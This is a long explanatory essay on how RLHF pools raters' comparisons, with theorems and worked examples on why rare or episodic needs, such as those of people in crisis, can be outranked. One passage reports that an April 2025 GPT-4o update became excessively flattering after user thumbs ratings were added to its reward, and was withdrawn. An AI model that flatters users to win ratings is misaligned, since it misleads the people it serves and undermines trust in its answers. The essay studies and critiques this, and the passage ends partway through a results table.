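# Aggregated preference training and people whose needs vary over time

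## How preference training pools judgements, and what it means for needs to vary

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce responses people prefer. Raters compare pairs of responses, developers fit a second model to the raters' choices, and the second model's scores steer the training of the first. In the usual method, pooled training, developers combine choices made by many raters on many different days into one dataset, and the model fitted to it gets no information about who made each choice or what condition they were in.

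Pooling does little harm when people want much the same thing every time they ask. But someone with a relapsing illness, someone who goes through mental health crises, or someone whose income swings from month to month may need one kind of answer in most weeks and a very different kind in a few. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether pooled training systematically serves such people badly. Researchers have measured parts of the question and proved theorems about simplified versions, but much of the answer still rests on inference.

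### From comparisons to a tuned model

After its initial training on web text, a language model only continues text, so developers train it on example questions with good answers and then apply RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 example answers for the recipe's first stage, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the second, and 31,000 prompts for the final tuning.

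Preference training uses preference comparisons, which record which of two responses to the same prompt a rater preferred. Raters often mark their choice on a scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers usually reduce these ratings to a binary signal before training, so a rater who found response A slightly better and a rater who found response B useless each contribute one win for A.

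Next, developers fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, give in this form:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

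Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the score. If the two scores are equal, each response wins half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

Suppose raters compare responses A and B to the same prompt 100 times, and A wins 70 times. The best-fitting gap between their scores is $\ln(70/30)$, about 0.85. Real datasets seldom repeat a pair like this, and the reward model has to generalise across similar prompts, but a score still summarises how often a response wins.

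The last step tunes the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name "policy": a rule that assigns probabilities to possible responses, given a prompt. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards what scored well. Left alone, this process would find and exploit the reward model's mistakes. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

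$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Preference training has included this penalty since its early use on language models. It appears in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

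When $\beta$ is small, a response that won 30% of the comparisons can almost disappear from the model's output. Liu and colleagues show that the exact solution to the problem above multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. In the 70–30 case, if the starting model produces A and B equally often, the tuned model produces them in the ratio 70 to 30 when $\beta = 1$, matching the raters' choices. When $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 4,800 to one. These ratios are not forecasts, because real training stops short of the exact solution and developers may rescale the scores first.

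Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, merges the last two steps by training the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula and the same penalty, so it pools judgements in the same way.

### What now surrounds the pooled comparisons

The question does not cover everything a chatbot does, because RLHF is only one part of modern training. Lambert describes a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify, such as mathematics problems. Much of the feedback now also comes from AI systems, whose judgements cost less than a cent each, compared with a dollar or more for a human comparison. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model picks the better of two responses according to a written principle. A newer variant gives the AI judge a rubric, a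 list of criteria for the particular prompt.

AI companies still use human comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes post-training that aims at the values in a published constitution, and also lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, plainly describes pooling when it says the model is optimised to give the "most widely preferred responses".

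OpenAI disclosed more about its mix of reward signals after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It released the update in April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several sources of reward: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's written Model Spec, and whether users like them. The update had added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

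An earlier OpenAI statement, which a user quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the fault partly to relying too heavily on short-term feedback and not fully allowing for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI was in effect admitting that a rating captures one moment. However, the statement concerned users in general, and OpenAI did not report whether people in a crisis fared worse than others.

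It is unclear how much of a model's behaviour comes from pooled judgements, because laboratories do not publish the weights they give to each part of training, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Some of it can be worked out by reasoning. Training on checkable tasks, such as solving equations, pools no one's tastes because the correct answer is the same whoever asks. A written principle can refer directly to a person's condition ("if the user seems overwhelmed, slow down"), which anonymous votes cannot. But an AI judge that sees only a prompt and two responses, like a reward model, lacks any information the prompt leaves out. Pooling probably most affects a model's manner, including the length, pace and warmth of its answers, how much it puts into one message, and whether it stops to ask. Lambert places the main effect of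 preference tuning there. Manner can determine whether someone who is ill or frightened can use an answer at all.

### Pooling people, and pooling one person's moments

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, supplied the term that most of the argument needs. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. In their notation, the value of a response $a$ is $u(a,z)$, where $z$ stands for the hidden part. The reward model has to give $a$ one score whatever $z$ was, so it must combine the different values of $z$ somehow. (It does so, they prove, by a voting rule known as the Borda count, which ranks options by their average rate of winning.)

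The variable $z$ can include the rater's identity, the occasion of the judgement, or both. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of raters whose preferences depend on the day of the week or the month of the year, while the training data omit the date. Pooling over $z$ can therefore combine judgements that one person makes at different times, as well as judgements from different people.

The 70–30 split could come from differences between people or from changes in each person over time. In one hypothetical town, seven people in ten always prefer A and the other three always prefer B. In another, everybody prefers A on seven days in ten and B on the other three. With enough randomly collected comparisons, the two towns produce the same win rate, the same score gap of 0.85 and the same tuned model, so the difference is easy to miss. To give the preferred answer, a model would need to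 know who is asking in the first town and what day it is in the second, where knowing who is asking wouldn't help.

A trait is a characteristic that stays stable in a person over time, and a state is the person's condition at a given moment, such as being calm, in pain or in crisis. Between-person variation is how people's typical needs or judgements differ from one another, and within-person variation is how one person's needs or judgements change over time.

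Research on preference training has mostly studied variation between people. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard formula treats all raters as sharing one preference mechanism, and they review many attempts to relax this assumption. Some models add a number for each rater's reliability, a few let reliability differ by type of prompt, and others give each rater a personal reward function. None of the models they describe has a term for the same person judging the same prompt differently on a bad day. Lambert does recognise change over time. He writes that human preferences "constantly drift", and lists taking inputs from one user at several times as one way practice departs from theory.

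A user's state is hidden from a reward model only to the extent that the text doesn't reveal it. Lambert gives the example of a user who writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. The panic is in the prompt, so a reward model can learn that people who write like this do better with a warm reply than a curt one, and pooling need not erase that information. The problem is worse in paid comparison work, where the rater is not the user. Lambert notes that professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular models. A calm professional may misjudge what a person in crisis would want. Thumbs ratings come from users who are in that state themselves, but only if they have the energy to click. We would need data to know how often people rate responses while unwell.

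### A stable need, a lasting change and a recurring episode

"Needs vary" covers three patterns, and training could fail one without failing the others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate a stable minority need with a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains a little, and the low-income students lose information they depend on. A low-income student in this example has the same need in every conversation, so their own history is a good guide to it.

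After a lasting change, such as losing their hearing or starting to care for a parent with dementia, a person needs different answers. A system that relies on old data will misjudge their needs at first, but less so as new data arrive. Giving more weight to recent conversations shortens this lag.

An episode is a bounded period in which a person's needs differ sharply from their usual ones, and episodes can recur. However much data there is, the person's long-run average mostly reflects their ordinary state. Giving more weight to recent conversations helps in the middle of a long episode but hurts when the episode starts and when it ends, because the recent record still reflects the person's previous state. At the start, an episode can also look identical to a lasting change. A month without work may be a gap between contracts or the beginning of long unemployment, and the person may not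 know which.

### One person in two states

Suppose a person uses a chatbot to deal with official letters and types much the same request each time, asking what the letter means and what to do. In 90% of conversations they are in an ordinary state. In the other 10% they are in an episode and cannot manage to read a page of instructions.

The chatbot can respond in two ways. Response A is brisk and complete, with every step and deadline in one message. Response B is paced, giving one step and checking that the person has understood it before continuing. Utility ranges from 0 for a useless response to 1 for an ideal one.

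| | Ordinary state (90% of conversations) | Episode (10% of conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Response A: brisk and complete | 0.8 | 0 |
| Response B: paced, checks understanding | 0.75 | 0.8 |

These numbers are invented. They make the wrong response worse than the right one by 0.05 on an ordinary day and by 0.8 in an episode, and it is an open question whether real needs follow this pattern. The example also assumes that the person's messages look alike in both states. If they did not, the chatbot could give A on ordinary days and B on bad ones, and there would be no trade-off. The same table would also fit a population in which one person in ten always needs B, so it can illustrate both kinds of pooling.

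Five views are available about what pooled training does to this person and what developers should do about it.

- Pooling itself loses occasional needs, because a method built on counting wins lets many slight preferences for A outweigh a rare and severe need for B.
- The harm is a rare-group problem, which developers can treat by training for the result of the worst-served group instead of the average.
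- Models should learn each person's preferences, through personalisation based on that user's ratings, profile or history.
- One shared model is enough, provided it is capable enough to infer a person's state from the conversation and respond accordingly.
- A steady standard protects people whose judgement varies, since what someone asks for or rates highly during an episode may be bad for them.

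## The view that pooling itself loses occasional needs

Critics who blame pooling itself point out that a preference comparison records which response won but not by how much. When slight preferences are common and strong ones are rare, the slight ones win, even if every rater is honest and the developer makes no mistakes. Most of the critics' case is mathematical, so we can state exactly what they have proved and under which assumptions.

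### A pooled fit counts wins

The central result comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues, who worked out where a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ends up when hidden context affects the raters' choices. Take $m$ possible responses to one prompt. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of comparisons, across all people and occasions, in which $a$ beats $c$, and set $p(a,a)$ to one half. The Borda count of $a$ is its average win rate:

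$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{c} p(a,c)$$

Their theorem is that the fitted scores rank the responses in exactly this order, so $r(a) > r(b)$ if and only if $BC(a) > BC(b)$. It assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs picked uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

The proof is short. At the best fit, nudging any single score no longer helps, and for the Bradley–Terry formula that condition works out as

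$$\sum_{c} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) \;=\; \sum_{c} p(a,c) \;=\; m\,BC(a)$$

The left side is the number of wins the fitted model predicts for $a$ in one round against every response, and the right side is the number $a$ actually gets. The left side equals $S(r(a))$, where $S(t) = \sum_c \sigma(t - r(c))$ is the same function for every response and increases with $t$. So a response with more actual wins must have a higher score.

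Suppose raters instead gave each response a number for how useful it was, and developers fitted scores to those numbers by least squares. The mean minimises squared error, so each response's score would equal its average utility over all the people and states in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count also averages over hidden context, but it averages ranks, replacing a response's utility in each context with the share of other responses it beats. Losing to a rival lowers that share by the same amount whether the response is trivially or catastrophically worse.

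Borda counts can also depart from majority opinion. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five voters and three colours. Two voters rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. A colour gets one point each time a voter ranks another colour below it, so red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five voters put blue first.

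They then tested the example on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons drawn from this population and a prompt asking for a favourite colour. After RLHF, the model answered "red" almost every time. When they removed green from the options, RLHF produced "blue" instead, although the population's preferences between red and blue had not changed.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues count this as a failure of RLHF because the majority lost. The result is less clearly bad for people with occasional needs. Two voters rank blue last and nobody ranks red last, so here the Borda count protected a minority from an option it disliked. Since pooling doesn't always favor the majority, the complaint against it must be that counting wins or ranks is an unreliable way to measure how much is at stake.

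### The person in two states

For the person who needs help with official letters, weighting the value of the brisk response A and the paced response B by how often each state occurs gives these averages:

$$\bar u(A) = 0.9(0.8) + 0.1(0) = 0.72, \qquad \bar u(B) = 0.9(0.75) + 0.1(0.8) = 0.755$$

so B is better on average. If the person always picks the more useful response, A still wins 90 comparisons out of 100. With only two responses, the Borda count ranks them by win rate, and a pooled fit puts A on top. Regression on utilities would put B on top.

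Variation alone does not cause this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and average utility give the same ranking if hidden context shifts the value of every response by independent random amounts from the same (reasonably well-behaved) distribution. Ordinary inconsistency, where a rater's opinion of every response varies a little, therefore does not make the two rankings differ. The running example breaks the condition because an episode affects the two responses so differently, putting A 0.72 below its own average and B 0.045 above.

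Comparing only two responses is also a hard case for the person, and adding other responses can help. Suppose raters also compare nine other responses, each slightly worse than both A and B on ordinary days, but better than A and worse than B in an episode. A beats each of the nine 90% of the time, while B always beats them. Over ten opponents, A collects 9.0 wins and B collects 9.1, so the pooled fit prefers B even with error-free votes. With eight extra responses, A and B would tie. Adding responses could just as easily hurt. Responses that fall between B and A on ordinary days, and below both in an episode, would widen A's lead. How a pooled fit treats a rare need therefore depends partly on which other responses the developer sampled.

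Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no way of counting the comparisons solves the problem in general. Their proof uses two imaginary worlds in which response $a$ is always worth 0. In the first, $b$ is worth 3 half the time and −1 the other half, so it is better than $a$ on average. In the second, $b$ is worth 1 half the time and −3 the other half, so it is worse on average. Error-free raters split 50–50 between $a$ and $b$ in both worlds. Any method that uses only the comparisons must therefore give the same answer in both, so it is wrong in one of them.

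Some experimental evidence, though from a distant domain, suggests that comparisons penalise safeguards that help only occasionally. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, studied backtracking, where a model goes back over its own reasoning to catch errors. They took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as a human rater, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Checking looks like padding when the answer is already right, and Response B's pauses to check understanding might look the same to a rater who has understood. However, the rater in this experiment was a language model, and the experiment did not involve anyone who was ill or frightened.

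Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit that holds even when people agree with each other. They treat the queries themselves as the voters, and a language model that cannot fully tell queries apart has to use the same strategy for many of them. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the model can then do worse than the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of available strategies.

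### Noise tells the model how much people care

Real raters make mistakes and change their minds, and this turns out to help. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, and that developers then pool the results. The pooled win rate is

$$p(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(A)-u(B))\big)\big]$$

where the average runs over users or, in the running example, over one person's states. Here $\beta$ measures how consistently people pick what is better for them, and has nothing to do with the penalty weight that shares its symbol in the previous section. At $\beta = 0$ people choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach error-free choice.

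The table splits A's pooled win rate into one half plus a contribution from each state. Ordinary days contribute $0.9\,(\sigma(0.05\beta) - 0.5)$, and episodes contribute $0.1\,(\sigma(-0.8\beta) - 0.5)$.

| Consistency of choices | Push from ordinary days | Push from episodes | A's pooled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | +0.022 | −0.033 | 0.489 |
| β = 5 | +0.056 | −0.048 | 0.508 |
| β = 10 | +0.110 | −0.050 | 0.560 |
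| Error-free | +0.450 | −0.050 | 0.900 |

At $\beta = 2$ the pooled data rank B first, which matches the averages. The order flips at about $\beta = 4.15$. Above that value, the more consistent the person is, the further the ranking moves from average utility.

This happens because noisy choices reveal how strong a preference is. Someone who slightly prefers A picks it barely more than half the time, so many of those votes cancel out, while someone who strongly prefers B picks it nearly every time. As choices become more consistent, slight preferences also start to produce reliable votes, but strong preferences can't have much more effect because those people already reject A nearly every time. In this example, an episode can lower A's win rate by at most 0.05, and the reduction is already close to that limit at $\beta = 5$.

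Developers usually treat rater inconsistency as a defect. If it reflects how close a choice was, clearer instructions or stricter screening of raters could remove information about rare, severe needs. This is an inference from the formula that nobody seems to have tested.

Zhao and colleagues point out that relying on the noise would also be risky, because it may not track strength of preference at all. Even if it does, a developer has to know the exact relationship in advance, and some plausible relationships still leave too little information in the data. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) raises a related worry that when evaluators pay more attention to some pairs than to others, the Bradley–Terry fit can be wrong even with unlimited data.

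Uneven attention could matter a great deal for someone in an episode, who may be too exhausted to compare two long answers carefully. Suppose the person's choices have $\beta = 2$ on ordinary days but only $\beta = 0.5$ in an episode. A's pooled win rate rises from 0.489 to 0.513, which ranks A above B. The person needs B as much as before, but their noisier choices during an episode look like a weaker preference.

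### How bad can the loss get?

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage with a quantity from voting theory called distortion. It compares the best average utility that any policy could achieve with the average utility that the training method delivers:

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the method's output}}$$

A distortion of 1 means that the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 2 means that it delivers half of what was possible in the least favourable population. Utilities run from 0 to 1. The number of comparisons goes to infinity, so the loss does not come from a shortage of data.

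They prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. The population that proves it looks much like the running example. A small minority values one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The large majority values the special response at 0 and everything else at some tiny amount. If the two groups have the right sizes, every response wins exactly half its comparisons, so no method can do better than guess which response is special. The special response nonetheless has a much higher average utility than the others.

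The size of the gap comes from the S-shaped curve $\sigma$, which is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. In an illustration from Gölz and colleagues, a user chooses the worst possible response over the best one only 1% of the time, which gives $\beta \approx 4.6$. Tiny preferences fall in the steep part of the curve and move the win rate by about 1.15 per unit of utility, while the largest possible preference, a full unit, moves it by only 0.49. The ratio of these two rates, about 2.34, is the value of the formula above. If $\sigma$ were a straight line, win rates would track average utilities exactly and there would be no distortion.

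Nash learning from human feedback, a proposed alternative to RLHF, matches this limit, while RLHF does worse. It treats the win rates as payoffs in a two-player game, rather than fitting scores. Each player proposes a policy, and the method looks for one that no rival beats on average. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a known voting rule called maximal lotteries, which picks the majority's choice where there is a clear one and otherwise randomises. In their colour experiment, a method of this family answered "blue".

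| | Free to move any distance from the starting model | Limited to staying near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between about β and a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

These are approximations for large $\beta$. The exponential result depends on a mismatch in which most comparisons involve a response that the starting model almost never produces. The reward model's scores are then accurate for that response and poor for the ones that matter. If the developer also picks the pairs in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when the compared responses come from the starting model, which is closer to textbook practice.

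Nash learning's better guarantee would not help the person with the letters. With two responses it simply follows the majority of comparisons, so with error-free votes it always produces A. With the nine extra responses it still produces A, because A beats every rival 90% of the time, while RLHF would switch to B. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026)) makes the general point that Nash learning's guarantee covers the population as a whole and does not extend to groups within it. The paper looks for a guarantee that holds for every group at once, but someone has to specify the groups beforehand. (Training for the worst-served group is a separate proposal, with its own view.)

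Distortion is also a coarse measure of what happens in an episode. If training settles on A, the person gets 0.72 on average instead of 0.755, a ratio of only 1.05. Most engineers would accept that ratio, which is far below the worst-case bound, even though the person gets a useless answer in every episode when a good one was available.

### One person in ten, or one day in ten

Anonymous pooled data cannot show whether only a few people have a rare need or everyone has it occasionally. No training method can recover this distinction, because the data doesn't contain it.

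Linking a rater's judgements to each other would help only if enough time passed between them. Suppose each rater chooses between A and B twice, without error.

| The rater's two choices | One person in ten always needs B | Everyone needs B one day in ten, choices months apart |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 90% | 81% |
| One of each | 0% | 18% |
| B both times | 10% | 1% |

If a person makes both choices on the same afternoon, the right-hand column becomes identical to the left, since someone in an episode at two o'clock is probably still in one at three. So a dataset that identifies raters and has dozens of judgements from each would still make changing states look like fixed differences between people if each rater gave all their judgements in one sitting.

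Statisticians have studied the related problem of recovering the hidden types behind a mixture of choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the types of rater in a mixed population, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey, gives a more positive result for a narrower case. If there are exactly two types, each follows its own Bradley–Terry model, and raters compare every pair among at least five items, then the win rates almost always determine both types. A developer with that much data on one prompt might recover an "ordinary" pattern and an "episode" pattern, along with how common each is. The patterns would still not show whether they came from different people or from the same people on different days.

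### Would better data or better models fix it?

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which makes the reward model output a spread of possible scores for each response. In the simpler version the model gives each response $i$ a mean score $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $s_i$, and predicts that $a$ beats $b$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

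where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread is a warning that something outside the text affects how people judge the response. The method also yields a summary figure, $r^2$, for the share of variation in scores that the visible text explains.

They tested it on Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons, in which some raters had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. When the model was trained on one kind of judgement at a time, its $r^2$ was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness. When it was trained on both together, without being told which was which, its $r^2$ fell to 0.53, which showed that the method had detected the missing information. Ranking responses by the pessimistic end of their spread of scores also made the reward model safer. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model ranked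 the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The best pessimistic version did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

Pessimism is attractive for the person with the letters, since A's worst outcome is 0 and B's is 0.75, but the method has to learn this from comparisons. With only A and B, a 90–10 split implies that the fraction inside $\Phi$ is about 1.28, and countless combinations of means and spreads give that value. The method could attribute all the variability to B. More responses would narrow the possibilities, but the impossibility proof with two imaginary worlds still applies. The experiment also required changing the data, because the original prompts revealed which kind of judgement the rater was making. The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the dataset to hide it. The experiment doesn't show how often a real user's state is this well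 hidden, which is central to the view that one shared model is enough.

Another proposal is to record how long people take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of choice in psychology. In this model, a person decides when noisy evidence for one option or the other reaches a threshold. A strong preference makes the evidence build faster, so the person chooses sooner. Without the response times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

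They code each choice $z_i$ as +1 or −1, depending on which option won, and derive a weight $w_b(t)$ for each response time $t$, given the threshold $b$. They prove that the average of $z_i\,w_b(t_i)$ over many choices equals the average difference in utility, and show how to estimate the threshold from the same data. The method needs only one choice per anonymous person, and in theory it reduces distortion to 1. In the running example, a few fast votes for B, which indicate strong preferences, would outweigh many slow votes for A.

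The test on real people used an existing experiment in which 98 participants chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later. From 5,000 anonymous choices, the method's estimate of the direction of the group's average preferences had a similarity of 0.998 to the target, where 1 is perfect. The standard fit levelled off at about 0.993. The improvement is real but small, and choosing between two sums of money is much simpler than comparing two pages of advice.

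The bigger problem for episodic needs is that Echenique and colleagues assume everyone shares one decision threshold, though they acknowledge that caution may vary between people or over time. Illness, exhaustion and fear can all slow a person's decisions. The method would treat those slow choices as a sign of near indifference, and so give the least weight to the votes it was meant to preserve. Standard preference datasets also do not record response times, although adding them would be easy.

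Asking the same question several times would also reveal intensity. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study repeated comparisons by the same user on the same task, to rank language models by average utility. The number of repeats their method needs grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models, and they prove that no method can improve on that growth. Current practice falls short of even modest repetition. The public leaderboard Chatbot Arena had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. For someone whose needs change, the repeats would also have to fall within one episode, when the person may least want to answer the same question again.

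The most direct fix is to ask people how much better one response is than another. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that adding a small number of numerical ratings to ordinary comparisons keeps distortion below a constant. People could supply some of these ratings by flagging especially bad responses. Many developers already collect ratings on a scale but discard part of this information by reducing them to wins and losses. The ratings would need careful handling, because a "much better" from an ordinary day might not mean the same thing as a "much better" from an episode. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning strength of preference, can compare strengths across two domains only if the training data link them, and the same limit may apply to ordinary days and episodes.

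All these repairs aim at average utility over the ratings collected, and episodes may make up a smaller share of ratings than of conversations. In the running example, B has the higher average only if episodes make up more than about 5.9% of ratings. If they account for 10% of conversations but only 5% of ratings, even a perfect estimate of the average puts A ahead, by 0.76 to 0.7525.

### The size of the loss in practice

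The theorems establish that pooled comparisons can rank responses in the wrong order, and that more data of the same kind will not correct it. They establish little about how often this happens or how much it harms people. Distortion bounds describe the worst possible population, and distortion in real populations may be much lower. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a review, lists a follow-up paper whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", so researchers do not agree on how serious a problem the bounds show. The proofs also treat one prompt at a time and assume that the reward model can give any response any score. A real reward model generalises across millions of prompts, which could obscure rare needs further or help the model detect signs of them.

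Even within the running example, the outcome depends heavily on details that nobody has measured. At $\beta = 4.6$, A wins 50.4% of pooled comparisons, and its score is only 0.016 higher than B's. If the starting model produces A and B equally often, and developers tune it with the penalty weight of 0.1 from the earlier 70–30 example, the exact solution produces A about 54% of the time. The person in an episode would then get a useless answer only slightly more often than before tuning. With error-free raters, the same tuning would favour A by more than three billion to one.

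To place a real system between these extremes, researchers would need to know how consistently people choose, how strong their preferences are in each state, and how many of the ratings come from people in an episode. There seem to be no published estimates of any of these for a deployed chatbot.

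## The view that the harm is a rare-group problem

Fairness researchers have found that a model trained to do well on average can do badly for a small group, because a small group barely affects the average. On this view, people in an episode are such a group, and developers should protect them as they would any other, by training the model to improve results for whichever group it serves worst. Researchers have tested this method on working models, and it often helps.

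### What an average hides

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained an image model to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They built the dataset so that waterbirds usually appeared against water and landbirds against land. The model classified 97.3% of test images correctly, but only 60.0% of those in its worst group. Just 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land, so mistakes on such images added little to the training loss.

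Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. The worst-group objective minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell$ for the loss, and $P_g$ for the data from group $g$. The formula comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which deals with cases where future data may differ from the training data. The developer specifies a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions the model might meet, and minimises the loss under the worst of them:

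$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every mixture of the known groups, the worst mixture consists entirely of the hardest group, since adding an easier group can only lower the loss. The second formula then reduces to the first.

Changing the objective achieved little by itself. Large networks can fit nearly every training example, so almost no training loss is left to reduce in any group, and the failures show up only on new data. Sagawa and colleagues got large gains once they also stopped training early.

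| Test accuracy | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Worst-group training, stopped early: average | Worst-group training, stopped early: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour in celebrity photos | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The worst group gained between 12 and 47 points, while the average fell by 1 to 4 points. The developer needs a group label for each training example, but the finished model can be used without one. This could suit needs that come in episodes, because a developer might collect labelled examples from volunteers and then deploy the model without asking users about their condition.

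### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the idea to preference comparisons. They assume that raters fall into a few groups with different reward functions, and that the developer doesn't know who belongs to which. Their method has three steps:

1. Start with several reward models, and assign each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices.
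2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its own raters, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
3. Tune the language model. At each update, find the group with the lowest expected reward and adjust the policy to raise it.

The third step aims at

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$ and the penalty is the usual one for drifting from the starting model. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, a single pooled reward model also applies a rule for combining people's preferences, but leaves it implicit. MaxMin-RLHF at least states its rule.

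To show the problem, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different preferences and fitted a single reward model to both groups' choices. The table gives the share of choices that the model predicted correctly, where guessing would score 50%. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the average weighted by group size.

| Ratio of the groups | Majority | Minority | All raters, weighted by group size |
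|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the pooled model predicted the minority's choices worse than chance. Its accuracy over all raters was still as good as when the groups were equal in size, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would miss the problem.

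They then tuned Tulu2-7B, a small open model, and had GPT-4 compare the tuned model's answers with the original's. Each cell below gives the win rates for groups A and B. B is the minority in the 10:1 row.

| Training | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
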